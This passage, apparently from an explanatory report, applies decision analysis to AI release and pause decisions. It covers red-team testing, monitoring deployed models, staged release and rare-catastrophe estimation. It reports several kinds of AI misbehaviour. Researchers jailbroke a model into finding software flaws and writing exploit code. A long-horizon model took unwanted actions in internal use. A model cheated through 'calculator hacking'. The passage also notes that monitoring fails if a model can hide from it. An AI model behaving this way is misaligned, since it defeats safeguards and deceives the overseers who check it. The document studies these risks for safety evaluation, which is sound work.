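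The rule can stop testing too early when the success rate is near zero, because a string of failures soon produces a narrow interval even if the model would succeed once in a few hundred attempts. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit. Pilditch tried this on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%. The program ran 910 trials and estimated the rate at 0.8%, compared with 120 trials and an estimate of 2.7% without the multiplier.

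In nine other trials, covering three kinds of score at three levels of performance, the optstop software would have cut between 57% and 97% of about 2,000 planned attempts. The final scores differed from those of the full tests by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the nine had a success rate below 1%, so the extra caution never applied. Optstop would probably cut a smaller share of attempts in tests of rare, dangerous abilities.

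Stopping early doesn't bias a Bayesian analysis with a fixed prior, because the posterior depends on the data and not on the plan for collecting them. The weakness of optstop for a release decision is that its limit on interval width doesn't depend on the consequences. Suppose the model in the worked example had succeeded in 45 of 100 runs. Gated access would be so clearly the best option that even knowing p exactly would be worth less than $1 million a year. Narrowing a 97% interval to 5 percentage points would still take about 1,900 runs in total.

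The rule can also end testing too soon. If the potential harm were so great that the choice depended on whether p was above 0.3%, an interval from zero to just under 1% would satisfy even the stricter version of the rule without showing which side of 0.3% p was on.

Pilditch recognizes the distinction and recommends precision for evaluators who want to describe how well a model performs. That suits a public institute, whose readers face different decisions. A developer with a single decision can instead use the value of information to choose test runs that might change that decision.

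### How much a clean result can prove

*Red-teaming* means attacking a model with hostile prompts to see whether it produces something harmful. Developers often report that a model produced nothing harmful in such a test. Kaur (2026) calculates how much this result should change anyone's mind in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

Suppose a dangerous model would respond harmfully to a share q of the prompts, and an acceptable model to half that share. The chance of a clean result on n independent prompts is (1 − q)ⁿ for the dangerous model and (1 − q/2)ⁿ for the acceptable one. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by the *likelihood ratio*

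Λ = ((1 − q) / (1 − q/2))ⁿ

Let O be the odds of danger before the test, and let C be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing is better when the expected cost of danger is no more than the expected cost of delay, which means that the odds after the test, O × Λ, must be at most 1/C. The clean result therefore has to achieve

Λ ≤ 1 / (C × O)

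With even odds and a cost ratio of 100, Λ has to be 1/100 or less. That leaves a probability of danger of at most 1/101, the same cutoff as b/(b + L) when the loss is 100 times the gain. Solving for n gives the size of the test:

| Harm rate of the dangerous model | Prompts needed, all with harmless responses |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, enough for only the first row. Real tests would need to be even larger because many prompts resemble one another.

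These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the acceptable model has half the dangerous model's harm rate. If the acceptable model never responded harmfully, 459 prompts would be enough in the first row. If its harm rate were only 10% lower than the dangerous model's, the developer would need 4,562. Lowering the prior probability of danger from 50% to 10% cuts the 915 prompts to 478.

AdvBench, a widely used set of hostile prompts, has 520. If a dangerous model responds harmfully to 1 in 100 prompts, a test with no harmful responses divides the odds of danger by about 14. One harmful response still divides the odds by 7, because a dangerous model would average about five. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, a test with no harmful responses divides the odds by only 1.3, and one harmful response multiplies them by 1.5. A developer that starts from even odds with a cost ratio of 100 would withhold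 the model after any result on AdvBench, so running that test alone has no value for the decision.

A test large enough to justify release can still be nearly worthless, because acceptable models rarely pass it. The acceptable model in the first row responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 200, so it has only about a 1% chance of answering 915 prompts without a harmful response. The same is true in the other two rows. A developer that requires no harmful responses would therefore withhold almost every acceptable model. A larger test that allows some harmful responses works much better. With 5,000 prompts, the same cutoff allows up to 29 harmful responses, so about 82% of acceptable models would pass, along with fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous ones.

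Better red-teaming can reduce the number of trials needed. Kaur applies the same formula to a whole campaign by skilled attackers who adapt to the model's answers, and counts the campaign as one trial. Suppose such a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. Three independent failed campaigns would then justify release at even odds and a cost ratio of 100. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the developer would need 12. To judge how strongly a failed campaign supports release, the developer therefore has to know how often the attackers succeed against acceptable models as well as dangerous ones.

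### What waiting costs

For an AI developer, the main drawback of a test may be the time it takes. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) defines the *cost of delay* as the value a test result would have if it arrived at once, minus its value when it arrives late. The paper compares two hypothetical toxicity tests for a regulator that restricts a chemical only when it is 95% sure that the risk exceeds a target. One test takes a year and costs $5,000, while the other takes five years, costs $5 million and is much more precise.

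If both results arrived at once, the slow, precise test would be worth more than the quick one, $36.7 billion against $31.4 billion. With the delay included, the quick test is worth $28.9 billion and the slow one $23.1 billion, because people remain exposed to the chemical while the regulator waits. When the regulator knew more at the start, the slow test was worth more even with the delay.

In the worked example, the cost of delay depends on what the developer does with the model during testing. Suppose that a newer model will replace this one after a year, that ten more runs take a week, and that 100 more take ten weeks. These are the gains over settling for gated access at once, in billions of dollars:

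| During testing | Ten more runs | 100 more runs |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | 1.05 | 0.77 |
| Give gated access | 1.11 | 1.39 |

If nobody can use the model in the meantime, the short test is better, and ten runs are not worth a delay of more than about three months. If vetted users already have access, waiting loses only the extra benefit of broad release, so the long test is better. Runs on a simulated network can happen in parallel, so 100 need not take much longer than ten. Laboratory trials with human participants are much harder to speed up.

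### How much testing a regulator can demand

The cost of testing is also a legal question, because European Union law requires regulators to act proportionately. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, apply that principle to the tests that the EU can require of AI companies. Several of them work at the European AI Office, though they wrote the article, which appeared in *Science* in February, in a personal capacity. Under their reading, a required test has to meet three conditions:

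- **Suitable.** It gives meaningful information about the risk, which means that it is realistic, sensitive to changes in ability, specific to the danger in question and scientifically rigorous.
- **Necessary.** No other test is at least as informative and less of a burden.
- **Balanced.** Its burden doesn't clearly outweigh the information it provides.

They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to find unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of three tests they consider, shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help probably couldn't find flaws in real software, unless it is failing deliberately. Passing is much weaker evidence that it could, so a regulator could then ask for BountyBench, which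 is more realistic, or CyberGym, which covers more flaws and appears to cost the most.

Mougan and colleagues say that nobody yet has a good method for weighing information against burden, and they doubt that a single measure can capture how informative a test is. For a specified decision, the expected value of sample information (EVSI) is such a measure, and a test is worthwhile if its EVSI exceeds the costs of testing and delay. Someone must still decide whether to calculate it with the regulator's utilities or the company's.

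The two approaches also differ on small companies. Mougan and colleagues would weigh a test's burden relative to the company's size and resources. But a dangerous model does the same harm whoever releases it, so a test can be worth its cost to society even if the developer can't afford it. In that case, the regulator would do better to pay for the test than to waive it.

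## When to pause or shut down a system already in use

Developers keep getting evidence about a model after release, as users report problems, monitors flag suspicious requests, and outside researchers publish new ways around the safeguards. A model that was safe at launch may also become dangerous later. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, point out that users may find new applications or new ways of prompting a model, and that its developer may retrain it or connect it to more tools. Stopping the model also harms people who have built their work around it, because they suddenly lose access.

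### Detecting a hidden change

Statisticians call this problem *quickest change detection*. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces it to factory quality control in the 1920s, when Shewhart proposed raising an alarm whenever a single measurement fell outside set limits. That rule ignores earlier measurements, so it can be very slow to detect a small change. In the 1960s, Shiryaev found the best rule for a Bayesian version of the problem.

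In Shiryaev's problem, a process starts out normal and changes at an unknown time ν. In each period, if the change hasn't happened yet, it happens with a fixed probability ρ, called the *hazard rate*. The observer never sees the change directly, only data that look somewhat different afterward, and has to choose a time T to raise the alarm. The aim is to minimize

P(T < ν) + λ × E[delay]

The first term is the probability of a false alarm. The second is the average delay in noticing a real change, multiplied by λ, the penalty for each period of delay.

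The observer updates the probability p that the change has already happened in two steps. The first adds the chance that it happened since the last update:

p̃ = p + (1 − p)ρ

The second takes in the new observation, which is Λ times as likely after the change as before it:

new p = p̃Λ / (p̃Λ + 1 − p̃)

Shiryaev proved that the best rule is to raise the alarm as soon as p reaches a fixed cutoff. The more harm each period of delay does, the lower the cutoff should be. The proof assumes a constant hazard rate and observations that are independent of one another before and after the change. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) notes that exactly optimal rules are hard to find when observations aren't independent. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. The hazard probably jumps whenever the developer adds a tool, and attackers copy one another, so one week's reports resemble the previous week's.

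### Weekly monitoring of a released model

As an invented example, suppose a model has a 1% chance each week of becoming dangerous, and then stays dangerous. A safe week of use is worth 1, a dangerous week is worth −20, and a paused week is worth 0. Under the b/(b + L) rule, the developer pauses for the week when p, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above 1/21, or 4.76%. Every Monday the developer gets one of three monitoring results and decides whether to pause for the week ahead.

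| Monday's result | Chance if safe | Chance if dangerous | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong warning | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| Weak warning | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| Quiet | 89% | 60% | 0.67 |

The developer begins certain that the model is safe. By the first Monday the hazard has raised p to 1%, and a strong warning raises it to

0.01 × 10 / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99) = 9.2%

so the developer pauses at once. A weak warning gives only 2.9%, and the model keeps running. By the next Monday the hazard has raised that to 3.9%, and a second weak warning takes it to 10.9%.

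| First Monday | Second Monday | Probability of danger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | | 9.2% | Pause |
| Weak | | 2.9% | Keep running |
| Weak | Weak | 10.9% | Pause |
| Weak | Quiet | 2.7% | Keep running |
| Quiet | Weak | 4.85% | Pause |
| Quiet | Quiet | 1.1% | Keep running |

One weak warning is enough on any Monday except the first. It isn't enough then only because the developer started out certain, and few developers could honestly claim to be certain. If the developer had started at 3% instead of zero, a weak warning on the first Monday would raise the probability to 11%.

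Most of these pauses are false alarms. From the second Monday on, any warning triggers a pause, and a safe model produces a warning in 11% of weeks. When the developer pauses at a 9.2% probability of danger, there is a 91% chance that nothing is wrong. Accepting these false alarms lets the developer catch a dangerous model after an average of one and a half dangerous weeks. Halme and Koivunen show that stopping at a cutoff of 1 − α keeps the probability of a false alarm below α. An engineer who applied the customary 5% limit here would leave the model running until the probability of danger reached 95%, when each further week has an expected loss of about 19.

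Quiet weeks never bring the probability of danger down to zero, because the model may have just become dangerous. In this example the probability settles at 2.1%. Without monitoring, it would reach 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵) on the fifth Monday and pass the cutoff, and the developer should then pause the model even though nothing has happened. To keep the model running indefinitely, the developer needs monitoring good enough that a quiet week is at most 82.5% as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Monitoring would not meet this condition if the model could hide from it.

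### When nobody knows the hazard rate

The Bayesian rule depends on the hazard rate, which a factory can estimate from past breakdowns. *On robust stopping times for detecting changes in distribution* (2018) argues that in practice the rate is hardly known. If the hazard were 0.1% a week instead of 1%, the first strong warning would raise the probability to only 1.0%, and the developer would wait for a second, which would raise it to 9.9%. If the hazard were 5%, the probability would exceed the cutoff on the first Monday, before any result came in.

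The *cumulative sum* procedure, or CuSum, needs no hazard rate. It keeps a running score W, and each observation changes it to

W = max(0, W + ln Λ)

with an alarm when W passes a limit h. The average time to a false alarm is then at least eʰ periods. For a limit of one false alarm a year, h is the logarithm of 52, or 3.95. A strong warning adds 2.3 to the score, a weak one adds 1.1, and a quiet week subtracts 0.4. The alarm therefore takes two strong warnings in a row, or four weak ones.

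This rule is much slower than the Bayesian one because its limit on false alarms does not depend on the loss from a dangerous week. With this monitoring, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about seven weeks to the delay, according to Halme and Koivunen's long-run formula. At a loss of 20 a week, that adds up to about 140 each time the danger is real.

Halme and Koivunen also simulated both kinds of rule, tuned to give a false alarm once in 1,000 observations on average. All the rules were slowest to detect a change that came at the start, because their scores began far from the limit. CuSum had the shortest worst-case delay, but the Bayesian rules detected many later changes faster. The slow start is a concern for AI developers because large numbers of strangers first try to misuse a model in the weeks after its release.

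### Why the weekly cutoff is only an approximation

The 4.76% cutoff is calculated for the coming week only. It is exactly right if pausing and resuming cause no loss and if this week's choice affects neither the danger nor the evidence in later weeks, but none of these conditions is likely to hold.

Even a short pause harms users by interrupting them. If that harm equals the value of one week of safe operation, p must be above 2/21, or about 9.5%, for a one-week pause to be better than continuing to run the system. The first strong warning is then no longer enough to justify a pause.

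If engineers can make repairs during a pause, pausing is justified at a lower probability of a fault. Suppose a week's pause would let them find and fix any fault, which would otherwise go unnoticed for four weeks. Ignoring new faults, pausing guarantees three safe weeks. If p is the probability that the system already has a fault, continuing to run it has an expected value of 4(1 − p) − 80p, which is less than 3 when p is above 1/84, or about 1.2%. Two weeks without monitoring would raise p enough to justify pausing for an inspection.

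A pause also stops the user reports that the developer relies on as evidence. In the example, three quiet Mondays after a strong warning on the first Monday would lower p to 4.4%, low enough to resume, but only if people were still using the model. If nobody is using it, a lack of reports is not evidence of safety, so the developer has to run tests or keep a few monitored users.

### Shutting down for good

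A permanent shutdown gives up all the safe weeks to come. Suppose monitoring will reveal, next Monday and every Monday after that, whether the danger has begun. With a hazard of 1% a week, a model that is safe now can expect 100 safe weeks. Running on is therefore worth 100 if the model is safe, and −20 if it is dangerous, because the developer would shut it down a week later. Permanent shutdown is the better choice only when p is above

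100 / (100 + 20) = 83%

If a newer model will replace this one after a year, the expected number of safe weeks falls to 41 and the cutoff falls to 67%. Poorer monitoring lowers the cutoff further, but never below 4.76%, which is the cutoff when pausing loses no utility.

Most developers can switch a model off and keep its weights, so they don't have to choose between running it and destroying it. Deleting the weights is better than pausing indefinitely only if keeping them is costly or risky, for example because someone might steal them.

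A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer pause it. Suppose open weights had the same weekly values, and the developer was certain at publication that the model was safe. Over a year it would expect 41 safe weeks and 11 dangerous ones, for a total of about −185. A hosted model that the developer could stop as soon as the danger began would be worth +41. The difference would be smaller if attackers soon moved on to newer models, but with these numbers the total for open weights is already negative after about ten weeks.

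### Option value

When more information is coming and only one of the available actions is irreversible, that action should require a stronger case. Economists worked out this principle in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied development that would permanently destroy a natural area. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. He proved that people who replace unknown quantities with their expected values choose the irreversible action too often, even if they are not risk-averse. The plug-in estimate is therefore a worse guide to publishing weights, which cannot be undone, than to opening a hosted service.

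Suppose publishing a model's weights is worth 10 if the model is safe and loses 100 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 5%. Publishing now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5, so a developer who thinks the only alternative is never publishing will publish. But suppose six months of hosted use would reveal whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would reduce the value of publishing a safe model from 10 to 8. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 8, or 7.6.

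If w is the benefit lost by waiting, publishing now is better only when

p < w / (w + L)

This is the b/(b + L) rule with the benefit lost by waiting in place of the whole benefit, which lowers the cutoff from 9.1% to 2.0%. If the developer could withdraw a dangerous model after losing only 5, the cutoff for releasing at once would be 29%.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, divides the value of waiting into two parts. In this example, 2.6 comes from being able to publish later, even without learning anything. The other 5.0, which economists call the *quasi-option value*, comes from learning. The developer should publish now only if the 4.5 is more than their sum, 7.6.

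If the hosted period never raises a false alarm, it is worth the wait as long as it would expose more than 38% of dangerous models. Waiting gains nothing if it would expose none, as OECD's *Quasi-option value* also points out.

Economists disagree somewhat about how far the principle extends. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain that the original results cover all-or-nothing choices and linear benefits. Later economists found exceptions when people can choose how much to invest, but Narain and colleagues consider these special cases that probably matter little in practice. Publishing a model's weights is all or nothing, so the original results apply.

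It is less clear how large the effect is in real decisions. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than valuing the forest correctly. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn more was worth over 75% of what respondents would pay for the improvement.

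The principle can also favor acting quickly. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, governments can't recover money spent on cutting emissions, but they also can't reverse the warming that happens while they wait. A running AI system can likewise do permanent harm while its developer gathers evidence, so the case for waiting to learn more supports pausing at least as often as it supports carrying on. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, objects that irreversibility is poorly defined, since any loss is in a sense irreversible. For a release decision, the developer only needs to ask how much it would have lost by the time it could stop.

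### Staged release

Option value is the main argument for releasing a model in stages. Shevlane and colleagues describe a developer who gradually widens a model's exposure as evidence of its safety accumulates from tests and early, small-scale use. At each stage, the developer makes a new decision using an updated posterior, and can reverse any stage except publishing the weights.

The weekly example can include such a stage. Suppose gated access keeps 40% of the benefit and lets through 10% of the harm, as in the earlier worked example. A gated week is then worth 0.4 if the model is safe and −2 if it is dangerous, which gives two cutoffs:

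| Probability of danger | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below 3.2% | Broad access |
| 3.2% to 16.7% | Gated access |
| Above 16.7% | Pause |

A developer who starts at 8% should begin with gated access. Five quiet weeks would lower the probability to 3.0%, making broad access the best option. The same cutoffs apply when the probability rises. After the strong warning that gave 9.2%, the developer should now restrict the model to vetted users instead of pausing it.

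This works only if the early stage gives information about the later one. Vetted companies are unlikely to attempt the crimes the developer is worried about, so a week without incidents may be nearly as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one. If it is 85% as likely, the probability that the model is dangerous never falls below 5.7%, and the developer never reaches broad access. It would have to add hostile testing or admit a slightly wider group at each step.

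Staged release has become common. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models first to selected partners. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that in September Google gave its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, a restricted first release instead of a public one.

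### A model withdrawn after three days

The US government order that blocked Mythos 5 in June 2026 also led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, three days after opening it to the public. The order, dated June 12, told the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

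The warning came from Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 past its safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, Λ was close to 1 for the claim that Fable 5 added new danger, and the finding should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of that danger. It was somewhat better evidence that the safeguards had gaps. But Anthropic had said at launch that it expected some narrow gaps, and testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the model without finding a method that unlocked its hacking abilities in general.

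The government saw the evidence differently. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that the government had run its own tests and that two federal agencies judged Anthropic's first fixes inadequate. Outside security experts agreed with Anthropic about whether other leading models had the same weakness. Access returned on July 1, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, so some of the disruption caused by the warning continued after the pause ended.

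Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the directive's standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. This is an objection to a cutoff so low that almost any warning triggers a withdrawal. Neither Anthropic nor the government published a probability of danger or an estimate of the losses from pausing, so outsiders can't tell how much they disagreed.

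### The conditions that developers have published

After the withdrawal, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating *jailbreaks*, techniques that get around a model's safeguards. It rates a jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. In a decision analysis, the first two criteria would help estimate the harm from a dangerous week, and the last two would help estimate how soon such weeks might begin. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak already causing devastation in power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It doesn't say what rating would lead it to withdraw a model.

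*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused one of its own models. During limited internal use, the model, which was built to work alone for long periods, took unwanted actions that tests before deployment hadn't revealed. OpenAI stopped access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model further and built a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

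The replay is a good test because a model with the old fault would probably fail it. But a small set of known incidents can't show how the model behaves in new situations, so OpenAI had good reason to restore only limited access. OpenAI set a similar condition for a model still in training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying its largest planned run would wait for "more evidence of alignment". In both cases OpenAI named the kind of evidence it wanted but not how much would be enough.

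The new monitor can also pause a single session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Interrupting one session is far less disruptive than withdrawing a model, so the monitor can act at a much lower probability of danger. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has since been tuning the system to interrupt people less often.

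## Rare catastrophes and the limits of simulation

A simulation averages only the outcomes it draws. This does little harm when most draws are similar, but it can reverse a decision when most of the expected loss comes from one unlikely disaster that the simulation may never draw.

### The catastrophe that never turns up

Suppose releasing a model is worth 6 units, less the cost of any catastrophe, and there is a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing 100,000. The catastrophe contributes 10 units of expected loss, so release is worth −4 and the developer should withhold the model. But a program that takes 4,000 draws will include no catastrophe at all with probability

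(1 − 1/10,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰ = 67%

If none of the 4,000 draws contains the catastrophe, the program reports an expected loss of 0 and recommends release. It can't report the correct figure, 10, because even one catastrophe among the draws raises the estimate to 25.

The typical size of the error, as a share of the true value, is

relative error = √((1 − p) / (pS))

where p is the probability of the catastrophe and S is the number of draws.

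| Draws | Chance of drawing no catastrophe | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 67% | 158% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 10% |

A million draws take seconds if the utilities are simple formulas, but may be impractical if each draw runs a detailed model of an attack. Reaching the same accuracy for a one-in-a-million catastrophe would take 100 million draws. Extra draws bring the average closer to the value implied by the analyst's posterior, but they add no information about the world.

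### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to take the rare branch out of the lottery:

expected utility = (1 − p) × average without a catastrophe + p × average with one

The program simulates each branch separately, and the analyst weights the results using p. In the example, the second branch then contributes exactly 10 units of loss, however few draws the program takes. This requires the analyst to identify the branch in advance and know its probability. If each posterior draw implies a different probability of catastrophe, the program should multiply that probability by the loss instead of simulating whether the catastrophe happens. Neither method helps with a disaster caused by a combination of inputs that nobody identified in advance.

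*Importance sampling* draws from a different distribution, in which the rare outcome is common, and weights each draw by its true probability divided by the probability the program used. If the program draws the catastrophe half the time, each catastrophe gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and counts as a loss of 20. Half the draws contain one, so the average loss is 10. With 4,000 draws, the relative error falls from 158% to 1.6%.

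The analyst must be able to calculate both probabilities, and the substitute distribution must be able to produce every harmful outcome that the true one can. If half of the catastrophe's probability came from a route that the program never draws, the average would settle at 5 and its estimated error would be misleadingly small. A route that the program draws very rarely is nearly as bad, because the few draws that include it get enormous weights.

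A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request it refuses once may succeed later. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate the risk of harmful answers. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced something harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced a harmful answer at least once.

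Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adjusting its internal activity. They sampled answers from that version and weighted each by how likely the original model was to write the same text. To keep the weights manageable, they could blend the two models or switch to the original after the first few words. The results matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. It also deliberately causes many failures. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) warn that this may be dangerous when the failures are severe, even during a test.

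The third remedy is to print the simulation's standard error beside each action's average. The standard error is the standard deviation of the utilities across draws, divided by √S. It is a useful warning only if the draws include the rare outcome. If no draw contains a catastrophe, the program reports both a loss and a standard error of zero for that branch. When the analyst doesn't know the catastrophe's probability, the rule of three is a better warning. By that rule, no catastrophes in 4,000 draws is consistent with a probability of up to 0.075%, and so with an expected loss of up to 75.

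### Forecasting the worst prompt

Importance sampling can show how often a model fails on a given request, but the developer also needs to know about requests that no test included. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a failure that only one prompt in 100 million would trigger. A test of a million prompts would probably miss it, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100 such prompts.

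Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from near misses:

1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior, even if no answer has shown it yet.
2. Convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
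4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some reason to expect a straight line. On a straight line, −ln p for the riskiest prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts succeeds 1 time in 10,000 and the riskiest of 1,000 succeeds 1 time in 1,000. Then −ln p is multiplied by 0.75, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.9, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should succeed about 2% of the time.

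Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low.

A developer shouldn't use such a forecast to calculate expected loss without correcting it. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and 86% of them are within a factor of ten, the average true risk is 3.4 times the forecast. If 72% are within that range, it is 9.7 times. The correction should be smaller here, because fewer than half of these forecasts were too low.

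The deployments in that study were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, and the prompts in both came from the same source. Real attackers change their prompts when a model refuses. Schwarzer and Niekum found large errors even without such a change. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts underestimated the probability for the riskiest of another 2,050 prompts by a factor of about 60. The method fails when the tail isn't straight, or when deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks.

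Schwarzer and Niekum split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large mock deployment, and train the model itself to reduce the forecast's error. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60. The training set still has to include the rare kinds of input.

### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has tested a method for predicting more common failures before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took anonymized ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They counted again in real use after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

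Across 60 comparisons, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the model's tools behaved. Better engineering could reduce these differences.

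The high correlation overstates how well the method did at the task that matters. Some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others, so even a crude forecast would correlate well with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall. The simulation was more useful when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, correctly predicting the direction of the change in 84% of those cases.

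Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehavior at about 3 cases per 100,000 conversations. A behavior just below that threshold would occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion conversations. The method therefore suits frequent, minor harms well, but a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

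### Losses with no average

Even if the developer knows how likely a catastrophe is, its size may be hard to average. Suppose the probability that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = 1/xᵃ

for x of 1 or more. This is a *Pareto distribution*, the standard example of a *heavy tail*, in which very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Its mean is a/(a − 1) when a is above 1. With a at 1.1, the mean is 11, but 47% of it comes from losses so large that fewer than one draw in 4,000 would contain them. Even with a million draws, losses too rare to expect once would account for 28%.

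When a is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, so the printed standard error never stabilizes. When a is 1 or less, the mean is also infinite. A simulation still prints an average, but that average tends to keep growing with more draws.

An analyst can end up with an infinite expectation without choosing a heavy-tailed distribution. Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, showed that with a common family of utility functions, small changes in the assumed distribution or the prior information can decide whether expected utility exists at all. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman combined this result with one about uncertain variances in what he called the *dismal theorem*. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sets out the theorem, which in its simplest case works like this:

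1. Let c be future consumption relative to today's, and let y be its logarithm, so that a disaster is a large negative y. Utility is c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ). When the curvature γ is above 1, utility falls without limit as c approaches zero, in proportion to e^((γ − 1)|y|).
2. If y follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation s, the probability of a disaster shrinks faster than its disutility grows. Expected utility is finite.
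3. In practice the analyst has to estimate s from n past observations. The prior for s is proportional to s⁻ᵏ, which leaves a little probability on very large values.
4. Averaging the bell curve over the posterior for s gives a predictive distribution called Student's t. Its tail shrinks only like 1/|y|^(n + k).
5. Each disaster's contribution to expected utility is therefore roughly proportional to e^((γ − 1)|y|) / |y|^(n + k). An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the contributions grow without limit and expected utility is minus infinity.

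More data increase n, which moves the problem to lower values of y but never removes it. With n + k at 20 and γ at 2, the contributions start to grow at about y = −20, where people would consume two billionths of what they do today. Weitzman's theorem concerns marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption, and also covers other distributions whose scale is uncertain. It implies that people should be willing to pay an unlimited amount for a small guaranteed amount of future consumption.

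### Where to put the bound

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, first objects to using a utility function with no lower limit, which implies that a society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance that it will hit. Nordhaus considers this unrealistic and suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

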